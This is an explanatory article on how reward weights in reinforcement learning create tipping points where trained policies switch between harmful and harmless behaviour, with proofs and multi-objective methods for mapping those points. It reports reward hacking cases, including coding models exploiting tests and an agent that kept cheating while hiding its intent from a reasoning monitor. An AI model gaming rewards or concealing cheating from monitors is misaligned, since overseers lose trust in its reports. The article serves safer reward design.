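# Where small changes in reward weights switch trained policies between harmful and harmless behaviour

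## Reward weights and the idea of a tipping point

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and a program scores the result with a number called the reward. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot receives positive reward for bringing the mug nearer the sink and negative reward for breaking it, and nobody has to program the route. Reinforcement learning has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go and poker, and developers use it to teach language models mathematics and coding.

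Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. An episode is one attempt at the task, and a policy's return is the total reward it collects in an episode. Designers often discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. Most tasks involve chance, so the fair way to compare policies is by expected return, the average over many episodes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the expected return of a policy π as J(π). A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher J. Training searches for an optimal policy but may not find one.

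Most tasks involve more than one thing that people care about. A hydroelectric reservoir, in an example from Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, should generate power, keep the farms downstream irrigated and not flood anyone. The usual practice is to give each concern its own component of the reward, multiply each component by a number and add up the results: so much for power, minus something for every time step in which the farms go short, minus a great deal for a flood. The multipliers are the reward weights. In the simplest case that matters for safety there are two components, and the agent trains on

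training reward = task reward − w × harm

where w is the weight on the penalty for harm. Sums of this kind are the normal case even where no human writes the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward code, receives feedback on the agent that the code produced, and revises it. Most of the resulting rewards are weighted sums, and the later rounds of revision mainly tune the coefficients.

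The weight w can often increase over a long range without reducing harm. Then, at one particular value, the best strategy changes altogether. This value is a tipping point, written w*.

### Two strategies and one weight

Suppose an agent has only two strategies. The harmful one earns 10 in task reward per episode and causes one unit of harm, while the safe one earns 7 and causes none. With a penalty of w per unit of harm, the harmful strategy returns 10 − w and the safe strategy returns 7. The two returns are equal at w = 3.

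| w | Return, harmful strategy | Return, safe strategy | Harm per episode under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 2.9 | 7.1 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | either (a tie) |
| 3.1 | 6.9 | 7 | 0 |
| 30 | −20 | 7 | 0 |

At w = 2.9 the harmful strategy is ahead by 0.1, and an agent that maximises return uses it in every episode. At w = 3.1 it is behind by 0.1, and the agent never uses it. Increasing the weight by about 7 per cent therefore reduces the harm rate, the expected amount of harm per episode, from 1 to 0. The table shows no other such switch. Raising the weight from 0 to 2.9 lowers the agent's return by 2.9 but does not change its behaviour.

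The value 3 is also an indifference point, a weight at which two strategies earn the same expected return. An indifference point is a tipping point only if the two tied strategies are the best available. If a third strategy earned 8.5 and caused 0.2 units of harm, it would return 7.9 at w = 3, while the other two would return 7, so 3 would no longer be a tipping point.

Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) give an even simpler example in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*. Their agent moves about a grid and earns c times its horizontal position, so it should go right when c is positive and left when c is negative. Changing c from 1 to 5 doesn't affect what the agent should do, but changing it from 0.1 to −0.1 reverses the direction it should go. They describe the general pattern as "piece-wise continuous with sparse discontinuities", and acknowledge that one can contrive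 exceptions but do not see them in practice.

The arithmetic above applies to agents that find the best policy. Real training can easily miss a difference of 0.1 in a return of 7, so the switch in a trained agent's behaviour may look gradual or happen at a different weight from the calculated one.

### What counts as harm

The formula leaves "harm" for the developer to define. One large class of harm is reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. If the household robot's reward depends on how little clutter is visible, it earns as much by hiding things in the wrong cupboards as by tidying them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the reward used in training the proxy. It applies the term "reward hacking" where optimisation shifts behaviour towards whatever maximises the proxy while performance on the true objective, which is what the developers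 wanted, gets worse.

Skalse and colleagues give a stricter definition that fits the two-strategy example. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the functions rank some pair of those policies in opposite orders. Suppose the correct weight for the harm to the people affected is 5. The harmful strategy is then worth 10 − 5 = 5 and the safe one 7. A training reward with w = 2.9 ranks them in the wrong order, 7.1 against 7. With w = 3.1 the order is right, 6.9 against 7, although 3.1 is still far below 5. The training weight can therefore be inaccurate and still rank the two strategies correctly, as long as it is on the correct side of w*.

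Side effects are another class of harm. They are damage that the task did not require and that the reward ignores or penalises too little. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that smashes a vase because swerving would have made a collision with the family dog 0.5 per cent more likely. Unsafe states are conditions that an agent should avoid regardless of how they affect its score, such as a reservoir above its safe level or a robot arm pushing too hard. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated robot whose task was to scratch a patient's itch collected at least three quarters of the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

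Harm can also fall on other agents. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) uses active inference rather than reinforcement learning, but one of its parameters plays a part similar to a reward weight. Two simulated agents can each cooperate or defect, and the parameter sets how much each one counts the other's interests. As it changes, play shifts sharply between defection and cooperation. The value at which this happens varies with conditions, and the paper explicitly does not claim that the shift is a phase transition in the physicist's sense.

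Researchers need to measure the harm rate separately from the training reward, whichever kind of harm is at stake, because a rising reward is no evidence that the harm rate is falling. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which revisits a set of small gridworld safety tests, found that direct optimisation reliably raised the reward the agent could observe, but performance on the hidden safety measure did not improve and sometimes got worse.

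### Three kinds of abrupt change

Many graphs in this literature show harmful behaviour staying near zero and then rising sharply, but they do not all plot the same variable on the horizontal axis.

On some plots, the axis is a reward weight, w. Each point is a separate, finished training run, and the runs differ only in w. A set of such runs is called a sweep. The two-strategy example and tipping points as defined above both belong to this kind of plot.

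On others, the axis is time within a single run, where the reward stays fixed while the policy changes. In the typical case that Skalse and colleagues illustrate, the proxy and the true reward rise together for a while, and then the true reward collapses as the proxy keeps rising. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes a search agent whose reward rose for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. Across 325 runs on coding tasks, that step varied with the training recipe and also between repeats of the same recipe. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an interval around each onset, because the exploitation there tends to emerge gradually.

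The remaining axis is capability, where the reward stays the same and the model changes. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models on programming tasks with exploitable tests. By the end of training, the hack rate was 0.08 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.48 at 7 billion and 0.65 at 14 billion. They describe the pattern as threshold-like, which seems fair, though three sizes are too few to locate the threshold. The pattern also may not hold generally. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents by the gap between their scores on visible and held-out tests, and found that stronger models had smaller gaps, though never zero.

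The axes need separate treatment because a result on one does not transfer to another. The tipping point w* = 3 depends on the returns of 10 and 7. If a more capable model can get a return of 12 from the harmful strategy, the tipping point moves to 5, and a weight of 3.1, which was enough for the weaker model, no longer prevents the harmful behaviour. A run at w = 2 can also look harmless because the agent has not yet discovered the strategy with the highest reward.

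### Why a developer would want the map

In practice, people mostly set reward weights by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined published work on self-driving cars and asked the researchers how they had chosen their rewards. All eight teams that replied had kept adjusting a linear reward until the learned driving looked satisfactory.

The paper then worked out what some of those rewards implied. It compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nine of the reward functions came with enough detail for the sum, and seven of them gave the higher return to the crash. It went on to calculate an indifference point for each, here a crash rate instead of a weight: how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better policy. None of the nine required safer driving than the paper's rough estimate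 for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest would approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where the comparison is unfair.)

The same paper reports no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving systems and suggests that tuning had probably caught them. Tuning by trial and error can remove harmful behaviour, but it tends to leave the weight close to the tipping point if it stops at the first harmless result. In the two-strategy example, suppose a developer starts at w = 1, sees harm in every episode, and raises the weight by 0.4 at a time. Nothing improves at 1.4, 1.8, 2.2 or 2.6, which might suggest that the penalty does not work. At w = 3 the strategies tie, and if the harm persists the developer tries 3.4. The harm then disappears and the developer stops, with a safety margin (the distance between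 the weight in use and the tipping point) of 0.4. An agent trained at w = 30 would behave identically with a margin of 27, so nobody could tell the two agents apart by watching them.

A thin margin matters when conditions change after tuning, as they usually do. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* warns that hand-tuned rewards can overfit to the setting in which the designer tested them, and suggests that designers typically train the final agent for longer than the trial ones. Hayes and colleagues call hand-tuning a "semi-blind manual process" because the designer examines only a few weightings. They cite work on a wet clutch, which has to engage both quickly and smoothly. A single hand-built reward had given acceptable control, but a later study tried several ways of combining the two aims and produced some better policies. Using a language model to write the rewards does not remove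 the guesswork. In one round shown in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, eight machine-written rewards for the same button-pressing task produced success rates from zero to 89 per cent.

There can also be tipping points at high values of w, so setting it very high does not solve the problem. *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2018) trained an agent under six weightings of three penalties, one for time taken and two for accelerating. In the three settings that put no weight on time, the agent learned to do nothing, which avoids the acceleration penalties. The same thing happens in the two-strategy example if the safe strategy causes 0.1 units of harm by accident, so that it returns 7 − 0.1w, and the agent can also stand still for a return of zero. Standing still is then the best policy above w = 70.

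Behaviour can stay much the same across a wide range of weights between tipping points. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) trained simulated human arms to perform tasks such as tracking a target. With no penalty for effort in the reward, changing the weight on distance across three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference. When an effort penalty was included, giving it too large a weight made the arm fail the task. The paper concludes that designers need not find a unique set of weights. This insensitivity is also a reason for caution about harm, because ten settings that all produce good behaviour may lie within a single range whose limits nobody has found.

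## Why the best policy jumps when a weight changes slightly

On a graph with w along the bottom and return up the side, the two strategies of the earlier example are straight lines, the harmful one falling from 10 and the safe one level at 7. Every policy has a line of this kind, however complicated the task. Write T(π) for the expected task reward of a policy π and H(π) for its harm rate. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the expected return of the policy at weight w is

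J(π) = T(π) − w × H(π)

T and H are fixed numbers as long as the policy stays the same. Its line therefore starts at height T and has a slope of minus H. Very harmful policies have steep lines and harmless ones have flat lines. (If training discounts later rewards, T and H are discounted totals, which matters further on.)

An exact optimiser chooses whichever line is highest at the current w, so the best attainable return follows the upper edge of the family of lines. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) plots the same kind of edge, with the weights scaled to add up to 1, and describes it as piecewise linear and convex. Here, that means the edge is made of straight segments that get flatter as w rises. Two lines have the same height at the corner where they meet, so the best return has no break there. But their slopes differ, and each slope is minus the policy's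 harm rate, so the harm rate jumps when the best policy changes.

Take the two strategies again and add the third one mentioned earlier, which earns 8.5 and causes 0.2 units of harm.

| Weight | Best strategy | Best return | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.875 | harmful | 10 − w | 1 |
| 1.875 to 7.5 | intermediate | 8.5 − 0.2w | 0.2 |
| above 7.5 | safe | 7 | 0 |

At w = 1.875, the harmful and intermediate strategies both have a return of 8.125. A developer who watched only the return would see no jump there, even though the harm rate falls by four fifths.

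The survey also proves that, for weighted sums, an optimiser need only search policies that always take the same action in the same state (the situation the agent is in when it chooses). A task with finitely many states and actions has finitely many such policies, and therefore finitely many lines and corners. Between corners, the harm rate of the best policy is constant.

The same pattern appears in engineering problems unrelated to safety. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) studies a scheduler that decides which of several sources may transmit an update, where both errors and transmissions have a cost. A multiplier on the transmission cost corresponds to w. As it rises, the average transmission cost of the best policy (measured before applying the multiplier) stays constant, drops, then stays constant again. According to the paper, the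 policies on either side of a drop "can behave quite differently".

### Why the optimiser skips the compromises

A slightly higher penalty on harm often leaves the best policy unchanged, but at certain weights it switches the best policy abruptly to another. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its harm rate on the horizontal axis and its task reward on the vertical axis. In a finite task where policies may also act at random, *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) notes that these points fill a convex polytope, a shape with straight sides and sharp corners. The best policy at weight w is where a line of slope w, lowered from above, first touches this shape, which is nearly always at a corner. As w changes, the line tilts but keeps touching the same corner until it lies flat along a side. With any further tilt, the best policy jumps to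 the corner at the other end of that side.

The points along that side are compromises between the two strategies. With only the harmful and safe strategies available, an agent could toss a coin before each episode to choose between them, earning 8.5 on average with a harm rate of 0.5. Its return would be 8.5 − 0.5w, which ties with both strategies at 7 when w = 3 and is below the better of the two at every other weight.

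Jumps depend on a gap between the strategies. Suppose that a vehicle can drive at any speed v up to 10, earns v and causes v²/20 units of harm. For any w above 1, the best speed is 10/w, so the harm rate is 5/w², which declines smoothly with no tipping point. Each speed corresponds to a line, and the infinitely many lines together form a curved edge. Tipping points are likely where the choice is closer to all-or-nothing, such as whether to drive through the vase or around it.

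### A heavier penalty never increases the penalised harm

The edge only gets flatter as w rises, so the harm rate of an exactly optimal policy can never go up. This also has a short proof that doesn't need the picture. Take two weights, w₁ < w₂. Let policy 1 be optimal at w₁ and policy 2 at w₂, and write their task rewards and harm rates as T₁, H₁, T₂ and H₂. Each policy does at least as well as the other at its own weight:

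T₁ − w₁H₁ ≥ T₂ − w₁H₂

T₂ − w₂H₂ ≥ T₁ − w₂H₁

Adding the two inequalities cancels the task rewards and leaves

(w₂ − w₁)(H₁ − H₂) ≥ 0

Since w₂ − w₁ is positive, H₁ is at least as large as H₂. Substituting this into the top inequality shows that T₁ is at least as large as T₂, provided w₁ isn't negative. Raising the penalty therefore cannot increase harm, though it can reduce task reward.

The proof doesn't use states, actions or time, so it works for any set of policies, including the limited set that a particular neural network can represent, as long as the optimiser finds the best member of the set at both weights. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, showed that weighted penalties work for an arbitrary objective "over any set whatever". Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers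 by Linear Programming*, restate his main theorem. Applied here, it says that if a policy is optimal at some weight w, no policy with the same harm rate or less earns more task reward. Such a policy would have a higher return at w, so the first policy would not be optimal.

Brooks and Geoffrion add that for many practical problems no multiplier produces exactly the level of resource use the planner wanted. The same jump limits a developer's choice of harm rate. In the three-strategy example, the only available rates are 1, 0.2 and 0, so a developer who would accept up to 0.5 has to settle for 0.2.

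### When the penalty misses the harm

All of this concerns the quantity that the training reward penalises. If that quantity isn't the harm itself, the proof guarantees that the penalised quantity won't rise, but the harm still could.

Suppose a coding agent can cheat openly, cheat covertly or work honestly, and a monitor supplies the penalty.

| Strategy | Task reward | Harm the monitor records | Actual harm |
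|---|---|---|---|
| Open cheating | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Covert cheating | 9.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Honest work | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The best strategy changes from open to covert cheating at w ≈ 0.56, and from covert cheating to honest work at w = 25. At w ≈ 0.56, recorded harm falls from 1 to 0.1 while actual harm rises from 1 to 1.5, so a developer who relied on the monitor would conclude that the penalty had worked.

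Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, discusses a similar case from training. Baker and colleagues penalised a coding agent whenever a monitor spotted an intention to cheat in the agent's written reasoning. The agent solved more tasks honestly than without the penalty, but it also kept cheating, now with innocent-looking reasoning that the monitor almost never caught. Xu interprets this as an abrupt jump between policies. That may be right, but as Xu acknowledges, nobody knows how large the change in reward was. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a penalty can fail to stop the behaviour it targets than that a small change in weight can switch a policy.

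A perfect monitor doesn't fully solve the problem if training discounts the future. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, 1.5 units of harm that arrive 100 steps later count as only 0.55 units. An optimal agent may therefore respond to a heavier penalty by postponing harm, even if this increases the total harm.

### Small changes in value, large changes in action

The lines compare whole policies, while Xu's theorems concern the choice of a single action. The theorems apply to any change in the reward function, not only to a change in a weight. They use Q*(s, a), the expected discounted return of an agent that takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q*.

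Suppose that the reward for every action in every state changes by at most ε. Xu shows, following a standard result, that no value of Q* then changes by more than ε/(1 − γ). The reason is that a change of ε at every step adds up to at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this bound is 100ε, so a small change in reward can only produce a proportionately small change in the values.

The optimal policy isn't guaranteed to change continuously with the reward. It does if every state has exactly one best action, and this stays true for all reward functions close enough to the current one. A small enough change in reward then moves the best setting of a continuous control, such as a steering angle, only slightly. If the agent instead chooses from a finite list of actions, its optimal policy doesn't change at all, because it can't move slightly from one action to another.

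If two actions tie for best in some state, an arbitrarily small change in reward can switch the choice between them. Xu proves this by raising Q* for one of the tied actions by ε, which makes it the only best action, and then finding a reward function that produces the new values. Such a function always exists because Q* equals the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the best next action, so subtracting the second term from Q* gives the reward. The new reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, so can the change in reward that breaks the tie.

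Choosing at random among the tied actions doesn't prevent the jump. An agent that does this gives each of m tied actions a probability of 1/m. After the tiny weight change, it puts all of its probability on one action, so (m − 1)/m of the total has moved. That is half for two actions and nine tenths for ten.

These results allow the reward to change in any direction, but raising w only subtracts reward in proportion to harm. If two tied actions lead to the same expected harm, changing w shifts both values equally and the tie remains. Tipping points in w therefore come from ties between actions with different expected harm. On the graph, these ties are where lines of different slope cross on the upper edge.

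### How much change the best policy can tolerate

*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) defines the action gap as the difference in Q* between the best action in a state and the runner-up. An exact tie is the extreme case, where the gap is zero. Pokou proves that if no Q* value changes by more than some amount, the best action stays the same in every state where the gap is more than twice that amount. The factor of two covers the worst case, in which the best action's value falls by the full amount and the runner-up's rises by the same amount.

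Combining this with Xu's bound gives a guarantee for the reward itself. Suppose that the action gap is at least Δ in every state and that no reward changes by more than ε. The Q* values then change by at most ε/(1 − γ), and the policy is safe if twice this is less than Δ:

ε < (1 − γ)Δ/2

For γ = 0.99 and Δ = 1 the limit is 0.005. Lengthening the agent's horizon to γ = 0.999 reduces it to 0.0005.

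No better guarantee is possible without knowing more about the task. For example, a state may have two actions, each leading into its own endless loop. Subtracting ε from every reward in the better loop and adding ε to every reward in the other shrinks the gap between the two actions' values by exactly 2ε/(1 − γ).

Penalties for harm are usually much less disruptive than that. A change in w moves all rewards in the same direction, so the factor of two disappears. Harm may also be rare. If no policy can cause more than D units of discounted harm from any state onwards, changing w by δ changes each Q* value by at most δD, and the policy stays the same as long as

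δ < Δ/D

When harm of up to one unit is possible at every step, D is 1/(1 − γ), and the limit for γ = 0.99 and Δ = 1 is 0.01. If harm can happen only once per episode, D is 1 and the limit is 1. The two-strategy example matches this second limit. At w = 2 the harmful strategy leads by 8 to 7, a gap of 1, and the tipping point is 1 unit away at w = 3. The general-purpose limit of 0.005 is 200 times smaller than that distance.

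On the other hand, a gap of 1 in every state is a generous assumption. Consider a robot ten steps from a goal worth 1, with γ = 0.99. If it takes one step away from the goal, it can turn round and arrive two steps late, so the mistake reduces its return by 0.99¹⁰ − 0.99¹², or about 0.018. The general guarantee then holds only for reward changes of up to about 0.00009. The guarantee is this narrow because it requires every detail of the policy to stay the same, including many that don't matter. If two routes to the goal are equally long, for example, the gap is zero and the guarantee fails, even though either route would be fine.

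### Near-ties and small bonuses

A near-tie is a gap that is small compared with the likely changes in reward. Xu's jump theorems cover only exact ties, and the paper discusses near-ties informally. The guarantee above makes the idea precise, since the smaller the gap, the smaller the change that might close it.

Some common kinds of reward create many ties between policies. Developers often train language models with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. As Xu points out, every way of reaching a correct answer then earns the same reward. Suppose a coding model can pass its tests and earn 1 either by fixing the program or by editing the tests. Adding a bonus of 0.01 for shorter changes makes editing the tests the best policy if that takes fewer lines, while adding the same bonus for leaving the test files alone makes fixing the program the best policy.

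Xu treats ties between actions as an opportunity as well as a danger, because an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make whichever tied action the designer prefers strictly best. For example, a small bonus for following a format can make a model switch abruptly to that format.

Xu's main practical example comes from Aggarwal and Welleck, who trained models to keep their reasoning to a requested length. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.0003 for each token (a word or piece of a word) above or below the target. The models learned to keep to the length and were more accurate than a baseline with a hard token limit. Xu calls the length term a tie-breaker, but a small coefficient can have a large effect when it multiplies a large quantity. A response that misses the target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3, almost a third of the reward for a correct answer.

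### Changing the discount factor

Developers often adjust the discount factor γ to make training faster or more stable, without thinking of it as part of the reward. But changing γ can change the best policy, because γ determines how much less a reward counts when it comes later.

Suppose the harmful strategy is a shortcut that earns its reward of 10 and does its harm immediately, while the safe strategy earns its reward of 7 only after 20 steps. The shortcut returns 10 − w and the safe strategy returns 7γ²⁰, so the tipping point is w* = 10 − 7γ²⁰.

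| γ | Return of the safe route | Tipping point w* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 5.73 | 4.27 |
| 0.98 | 4.67 | 5.33 |
| 0.95 | 2.51 | 7.49 |

A penalty of 5 is large enough to prevent the harmful strategy at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.98. An engineer who lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.98 would therefore bring that strategy back without changing any reward weight.

A shorter horizon can also make an agent safer. Suppose the harmful strategy takes 20 steps to collect a reward of 10 and cause harm, while the safe strategy receives 7 immediately. The tipping point for the penalty is then 10 − 7/γ²⁰, which is 1.44 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.98 it is below zero, so the safe strategy is best even without a penalty. Whether a change in γ makes the agent safer depends on when the rewards and the harm arrive.

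Raising γ can first favour a strategy and then count against it, because the return of a fixed policy is a straight line in w but a curve in γ, and two curves can cross more than once. For example, a strategy might, compared with the safe one, give up a reward of 4 now, gain 13 at the next step and lose 10 at the step after. Its advantage is −4 + 13γ − 10γ², which is positive only when γ is between 0.5 and 0.8, so an agent with a shorter or longer horizon would avoid it. The monotonicity proof has no equivalent for γ, so testing an agent at two values of γ does not show what is best at the values in between. However, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) includes theorems on carrying incentives from one discount rate to another.

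Changes in the agent's surroundings can have the same effect, even when the reward function doesn't change. In an example from Ingebrand and colleagues, a treadmill stands between the agent and a reward of 10, and a reward of 1 is available elsewhere. If the agent is even slightly faster than the treadmill, it should go for the 10, but if it is slightly slower, it can't get across and should settle for the 1.

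### How often real rewards are near a tie

The theorems establish what happens at a tie and how far from a tie a reward function must be for the policy to be safe, but not how close real reward functions come to a tie.

Two informal assessments differ on how common discontinuities and ties are. Ingebrand and colleagues, who work on simulated control and games, expect discontinuities to be sparse. Xu thinks ties are common in language models, because many wordings are equally good and binary rewards don't distinguish between them. Both could easily be right about their own settings. In a finite task with a detailed numerical reward, ties occur at isolated weights, so a randomly chosen weight would almost never produce one. Binary rewards produce ties by design, but most ties between wordings are harmless. It makes no difference whether a model writes "glad to help" or "happy to help", and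 changing w would not separate them anyway. A language task therefore has far fewer tipping points for harm than ties.

The theory also does not determine the size of the jumps. A task with thousands of states can have thousands of corners, and at each one the best action may change in only a few states. Pokou's theorem implies that a small change in values alters the policy only in states with small action gaps. The proofs allow the harm rate to fall in a single large drop or in many tiny steps that look like a slope on any practical graph.

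Every result here describes optimal policies. Xu leaves out the noise of real training and grants that the framework "currently lacks systematic empirical validation". Xu's evidence consists of two training experiments, one with a slightly altered safety reward and one with about 200 ambiguous prompts removed from the training data, and a reinterpretation of other groups' results. Most of those results involved reward changes of unknown or considerable size. Xu proves that a bonus for acting randomly replaces the jump with a continuous, though possibly steep, change. Many training methods include such a bonus, so even a perfectly trained agent may not show the sharp corner that the lines predict.

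## Computing every tipping point with multi-objective methods

Anyone who trains an agent on task reward − w × harm has to choose w before seeing what trade-offs are available. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the components separate. The reward at each step is a list of numbers, one for each concern, and so is the value of a policy. In the simplest case, that value is a pair (T, H), where T measures task reward and H measures harm. A developer who knows both numbers can calculate the policy's return, T − wH, at any weight without retraining.

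Hayes and colleagues also object to tuning weights by hand because outcomes may not change in proportion to the weights. Doubling the weight on power output, for instance, may not double the output. They add that a single score explains little about a decision. For the robot that smashed a vase to spare the dog, the score might show only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. They would rather compute the available trade-offs first and then let the appropriate people choose among them.

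For weighted sums, it is useful to compute the convex coverage set, which contains at least one optimal policy for every possible weight. In a finite task a finite set is enough, and the tipping points are the weights at which neighbouring policies in the set perform equally well.

### Three strategies and two tipping points

Take the harmful and safe strategies from before and add a partly harmful one that earns 9 and causes 0.5 units of harm.

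| Strategy | T | H | Return at weight w | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 1 | 10 − w | w is below 2 |
| Partly harmful | 9 | 0.5 | 9 − 0.5w | w is between 2 and 4 |
| Safe | 7 | 0 | 7 | w is above 4 |

The harmful and safe strategies still tie at w = 3, where each returns 7, but the partly harmful strategy returns 7.5. A weight of 3.1 prevented all harm when there were only two strategies, but it now leaves half a unit of harm in every episode.

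If the partly harmful strategy earns 8 instead of 9, its return is 8 − 0.5w. It beats the harmful strategy only above w = 4 and the safe one only below w = 2, so it is not the best strategy at any weight, and the only tipping point is again at w = 3. A developer might still want this strategy, since it causes less harm than the harmful one and earns more than the safe one.

### Optimistic Linear Support

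A real task with S states and A actions has A^S deterministic policies, far too many to list in a table. Instead, the developer has a solver, a program that takes a weight and returns the best policy for it. The developer still has to decide which weights to try.

Diederik Roijers and colleagues developed an algorithm for this called Optimistic Linear Support. They based it on a method for decisions under partial information that Cheng published in 1988. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) sets out the algorithm's steps with weights that add up to 1. The algorithm works as follows on the three-strategy example, where w runs from 0 to 10.

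1. Solve at both ends. At w = 0 the solver returns the harmful strategy (T = 10, H = 1), and at w = 10 it returns the safe one (T = 7, H = 0).
2. Find where the two lines cross. 10 − w equals 7 at w = 3.
3. Solve at w = 3. The solver returns the partly harmful strategy, whose return of 7.5 beats the 7 of the two known strategies.
4. Add the new line and find its crossings with its neighbours, which are at w = 2 and w = 4. The old crossing at w = 3 now lies below the upper edge and drops out.
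5. Solve at w = 2 and w = 4. The best returns are 8 and 7, which the known strategies already achieve. No untested crossings remain, so the algorithm stops.

Five solves have found all three strategies and both tipping points. The crossings on the upper edge are known in this literature as corner weights. After the solves at the two ends, each solve either finds a new strategy or confirms a corner weight, so the number of solves grows only with the number of strategies and corner weights on the upper edge.

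A theorem of Cheng's lets the algorithm ignore the weights between crossings. Between two neighbouring crossings, the best return among the known policies is a straight line as a function of the weight. The true best return is convex, so it never rises above the straight line joining its values at the two crossings. The gap between the true best return and the best known return is therefore largest at one of the crossings. If the solver finds no improvement at any crossing, no improvement exists at any other weight either.

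The algorithm is called "optimistic" because it next tries the crossing with the largest possible gain. The best return is convex in w, so between two solved weights it can't rise above the straight line joining their returns. The first two solves gave 10 at w = 0 and 7 at w = 10, so the best return at w = 3 is at most 9.1. The known strategies reach 7 there, which leaves a possible gain of 2.1. After the solve at w = 3, the possible gains are about 0.43 at w = 4 and 0.33 at w = 2, so the algorithm tries w = 4 first. A developer short of computing time can stop once every possible gain is below some tolerance.

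A small error in return can still mean a large error in harm. The partly harmful strategy never beats the alternatives by more than 0.5 in return, so a solver that makes errors of that size could miss it. The developer would then find only one tipping point, at w = 3, and would expect no harm at w = 3.5, where the best policy causes half a unit of harm per episode.

Alegre and colleagues tested their version of the algorithm on a simulated robot arm with four targets, using neural networks to learn the policies. The algorithm solved the problem after five rounds of training. Competing methods, one of which picked weights at random, had not matched it after 15 rounds. Part of the efficiency came from combining policies. In each state, the agent takes whichever action has the highest value under any stored policy. In a small treasure-hunting grid, combining three trained policies this way recovered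 the whole convex coverage set.

### The interval on which a policy stays best

Optimistic Linear Support treats the solver as a black box. When the developer has a complete model of the task, linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints, gives the ends of each interval directly. Zhong and Ye (2026) note in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that every finite discounted task has a linear program that yields the optimal value and actions, and that general algorithms solve it in polynomial time.

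One standard form uses a variable x(s, a) for the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The constraints make the visits add up: the agent can leave a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. The program then maximises

Σ x(s, a) × [task reward(s, a) − w × harm(s, a)]

Changing w changes this objective but not the constraints, so the optimum again moves between the corners of a fixed shape. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy.

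To find how far w can move before the optimal policy changes, the developer looks at each action that the current policy doesn't use. Switching to that action changes the return by a + bw, where a is the change in task reward and −b is the change in harm. The current policy is optimal as long as none of these changes in return is positive. Switching from the partly harmful strategy to the harmful one changes the return by 1 − 0.5w, which is positive when w is below 2. Switching to the safe one changes it by −2 + 0.5w, which is positive when w is above 4. The partly harmful strategy is therefore optimal for w from 2 to 4.

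Xia and Ma (2023) use this calculation in *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* to balance the average reward against its variance. Their parameter enters the linear program in the same way as a reward weight, though it isn't one. Each action the policy doesn't use sets a limit on the parameter, so the policy's interval runs from the highest lower limit to the lowest upper limit. They call the interval's endpoints critical points and compute them one after another, starting from one end of the parameter's range.

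Checking one changed action at a time is enough, because a policy that no single change can improve is optimal. With 8 states and 7 actions, this means checking 48 single changes instead of more than 5.7 million deterministic policies.

The policy change from one interval to the next is usually just as small. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that, for almost all rewards and transition probabilities, neighbouring deterministic policies on the edge differ in their action in only one state, provided the agent could start in any state. Their algorithm solves the task once and then moves along the edge by evaluating single changes, which takes much less computation than solving the task again at every corner. The harm rate can still change a lot, because that one state might be where a robot chooses its route. Exceptions may also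 be more common in hand-made test tasks than "almost all" suggests. For example, if a gridworld has two identical vases with identical detours around them, both choices switch at the same weight.

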